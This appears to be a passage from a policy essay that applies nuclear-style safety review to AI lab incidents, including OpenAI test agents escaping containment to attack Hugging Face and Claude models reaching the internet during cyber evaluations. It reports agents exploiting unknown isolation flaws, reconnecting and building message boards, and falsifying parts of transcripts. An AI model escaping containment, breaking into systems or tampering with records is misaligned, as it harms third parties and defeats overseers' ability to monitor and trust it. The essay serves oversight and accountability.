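Under the five questions, the advice needed a formal evaluation. Agents moving through the network contradicted the assumption of isolation, and the effect was plainly adverse. OpenAI reports no compensatory measure that day, so the third question doesn't arise. The classifiers, another safeguard, were already off. The on-call staff may have had authority to leave the run going, but nothing published shows they had authority to accept weaker isolation. A DOE contractor in that position would have had to make the facility safe before investigating.

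The restart was probably the more important decision. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI approved it on 7 July and that researchers then launched experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.

The reactor rule's exemption for restored equipment would not have covered the restart, because OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about but had not restored the isolation. It concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' communications were. They could hardly judge whether the repair was complete without knowing everything that had gone wrong.

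A formal review might still have approved the restart. The agents got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about, so a reviewer who asked only whether OpenAI had fixed the known flaw would have approved the restart. To stop it, the reviewer would have had to ask whether the agents could still reach any shared service, and whether that was acceptable with the classifiers off. The first item in the test should prompt such questions, but they are much easier to think of now than they were in July.

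OpenAI says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It did not find evidence of its role until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) interprets the company's account to mean that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for alerts. It now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. Under this rule, the advice of 27 June would probably have been to pause, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it, which would answer the fifth question in advance.

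The outside review doesn't supply the information missing from the table. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI set. The review excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Its seven questions concern the models, their instructions and their behaviour, not the staff who kept the tests going.

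### Anthropic's open internet connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. It reported finding six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and then broken into real systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). These six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April.

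Anthropic had also run these tests without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models. It says this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". These tests weren't contained. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment, and its machines had live internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until July.

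The five-question test would not have caught this, because there was no note to apply it to. Nobody had accepted a degraded safeguard, since everyone thought the safeguard was working. Anthropic's prompt even told the models that they had no internet access. That statement may have been based on an email, a contract or a conversation in which one company told the other how the environment worked, but Anthropic doesn't say. If it was an email, it was in effect part of the safety basis, and nobody had checked that the machines matched it.

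Anthropic says the companies could have found the problem sooner by testing every possible route to the internet before starting, watching the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more carefully. Testing the routes seems the most useful because it would have revealed the problem before any model was running. A developer could require a signed record of that check whenever it switches off other safeguards for a test.

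Once Anthropic suspected a problem, it acted much as a DOE contractor would have to. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, before confirming any of the incidents. It identified all three the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, though it had trouble reaching one of them.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It points out that its models used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw. That difference matters more for judging the models than for judging the review process, because both companies relied on containment that wasn't there, and Anthropic's problem would have been far easier to find.

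### A disputed exemption from safety review

A decision that no review is needed can also go unrecorded. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), citing The Verge, reports on testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that was shown in court in May 2026. Murati said the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

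This is one person's account, given in a bitter lawsuit that Elon Musk brought against OpenAI. If the account is right, the lawyers' supposed clearance served as a screening decision, and Murati heard about it second-hand. A one-line note from the legal department, giving its reason and the name of the lawyer responsible, would have shown whether the clearance existed. The same kind of note would make it possible to check on-call advice and any other claim that the formal process doesn't apply.

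### Where the analogy breaks down

The first question only works if the developer has a safety basis to compare the note with. An AI developer usually has only a framework that it wrote, can revise, and may have worded vaguely. A developer that publishes exact figures for its monitoring will answer yes far more often than one that makes no specific commitments, so the test could disadvantage the more open company.

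Some models have hardly any published basis. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, for example, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The best substitute is probably a short internal statement of why a particular run is safe. For the ExploitGym tests, it could have been one sentence: the classifiers can stay off because the agents can't reach the internet or one another. The responders of 27 June would have been less likely to miss the conflict if they had had that sentence in front of them.

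AI systems also change much faster than reactors. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. If staff make 300 configuration changes a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes to screen each one, screening takes 50 staff hours a day and still misses gaps that arise only from a combination of changes.

Testing the result makes more sense than screening every change. Each night, a program could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment and stop the run if it succeeds. OpenAI says it is building tools that use its own models to keep testing its defences in this way. Such checks would also catch changes that nobody wrote down. They couldn't judge whether one engineer reading 20 transcripts a day is an adequate substitute for a monitor, so people would still have to review notes like his.

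Failure rates are another weak point. Plant engineers can often draw on years of test records for a common type of pump. The invented monitor's 95 per cent figure would come from sessions that staff already knew to be harmful, and new kinds of harm might be harder to spot. If the monitor catches only 80 per cent of the harmful sessions it reads, the 8 per cent gap in coverage reduces the overall rate to 73.6 per cent. The developer has no easy way to tell whether 80 or 95 per cent is right.

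Unlike pumps and valves, agents can also look for gaps. OpenAI found that agents could combine weaknesses that seem minor when assessed separately. Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, already doubtful on an offshore platform, is even less reliable if an agent is searching for the combination that fails.

Even the records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only in small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the record. Either way, an investigator would have to check whether an agent had altered the evidence, which is unnecessary when the fault is a sticking valve.

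The case for a stricter rule is stronger for AI because stopping a test run mostly means losing time and money, whereas shutting down a reactor carries some risk of its own. That risk is part of the case for letting a plant run with a temporary measure. The argument for a stricter AI rule is weaker when hospitals or other customers already depend on the model, but neither company's tests involved such a model.

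### Would people stop writing things down?

An engineer who knows that his chat message could count as an unapproved safety evaluation can easily avoid this by phoning a colleague instead, or by writing "monitor issue, handling it" and leaving out the 8 per cent. The developer would then record fewer violations but know less about what was happening. Bayer's crew at Institute wrote nothing about the missing solvent, and the day shift had no warning.

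The fear of consequences is realistic. OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 over what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). An engineer deciding whether to put a doubt in writing might well think of this dispute, even though it isn't about operating notes.

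Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

A developer can reduce the temptation to keep quiet by requiring a record. It could block a run from continuing with reduced monitoring until someone enters a reason and a name. The monitor's logs would show the missing sessions anyway, so the engineer would gain little by leaving them unexplained. The developer could also require on-call responders to give a reason before closing an alert. It should then treat an unexplained gap more seriously than a poorly argued entry, much as the NRC's 1996 enforcement policy was milder on owners that had evaluated a change without documenting it properly.

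People who report problems also need protection, as DOE recognised in its guidance on gaps in safety analysis. Anthropic describes its approach as a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faults in the process. This works best if the protection covers the report but not what anyone does afterwards. The engineer who discloses the 8 per cent gap should not be punished, but a manager who reads his message and does nothing should have to explain why.

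Finally, the review has to be quick when little is at stake. For most operating notes, the answer to the first question would be no, and the review would end there. The engineer will probably answer five minutes of questions, but if he expects the review to delay the release by two weeks, he has a strong reason to keep the message vague.

These replies are fairly convincing where software keeps its own record, as it does for monitoring, but weaker for conversations. If a manager told someone in a corridor that a model didn't need review, there would be no log of it, so the objection can't be dismissed entirely.

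### How outsiders could see the notes

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request the information it needs to check whether a developer of general-purpose models is complying. The Commission must specify what it wants, so officials would need some reason to suspect a monitoring gap before they could ask for messages about it. It is also uncertain how much the Commission could request about work on a model that the developer never put on the EU market, such as OpenAI's research prototype.

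Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Preservation matters because chat messages are easy to delete. But these demands came after the attack, so the notes could help explain it but were too late to help prevent it.

Auditors could look earlier. Suppose a developer's staff write 2,000 operating notes in a year, and 20 of them contain a safety judgement that nobody reviewed. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the notes, the share that NRC inspectors check at a new reactor, has about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. She could do better by using the monitor's logs to identify the days when coverage fell, then asking for the paperwork. Missing paperwork would also be a finding.

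An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, could see a decision on the day someone makes it. The METR review illustrates some of the access this requires. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the reviewers say it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. To find something like the advice of 27 June, they would also have needed the responders' tickets and messages, and permission to ask about staff decisions.

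METR has since called for independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active during an incident and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It accepts that a full investigation could take months. A commenter on a forum copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, went further and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if developers won't agree to it. Such access would at least stop a company from setting the limits of an inquiry into its own decisions.

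Otherwise, outsiders depend on employees. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he has a stake in the argument, but an employee may be the only person who both knows about a note and understands why it matters. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only maintains the logging might not qualify, although he could be the first to know that sessions are going unread.
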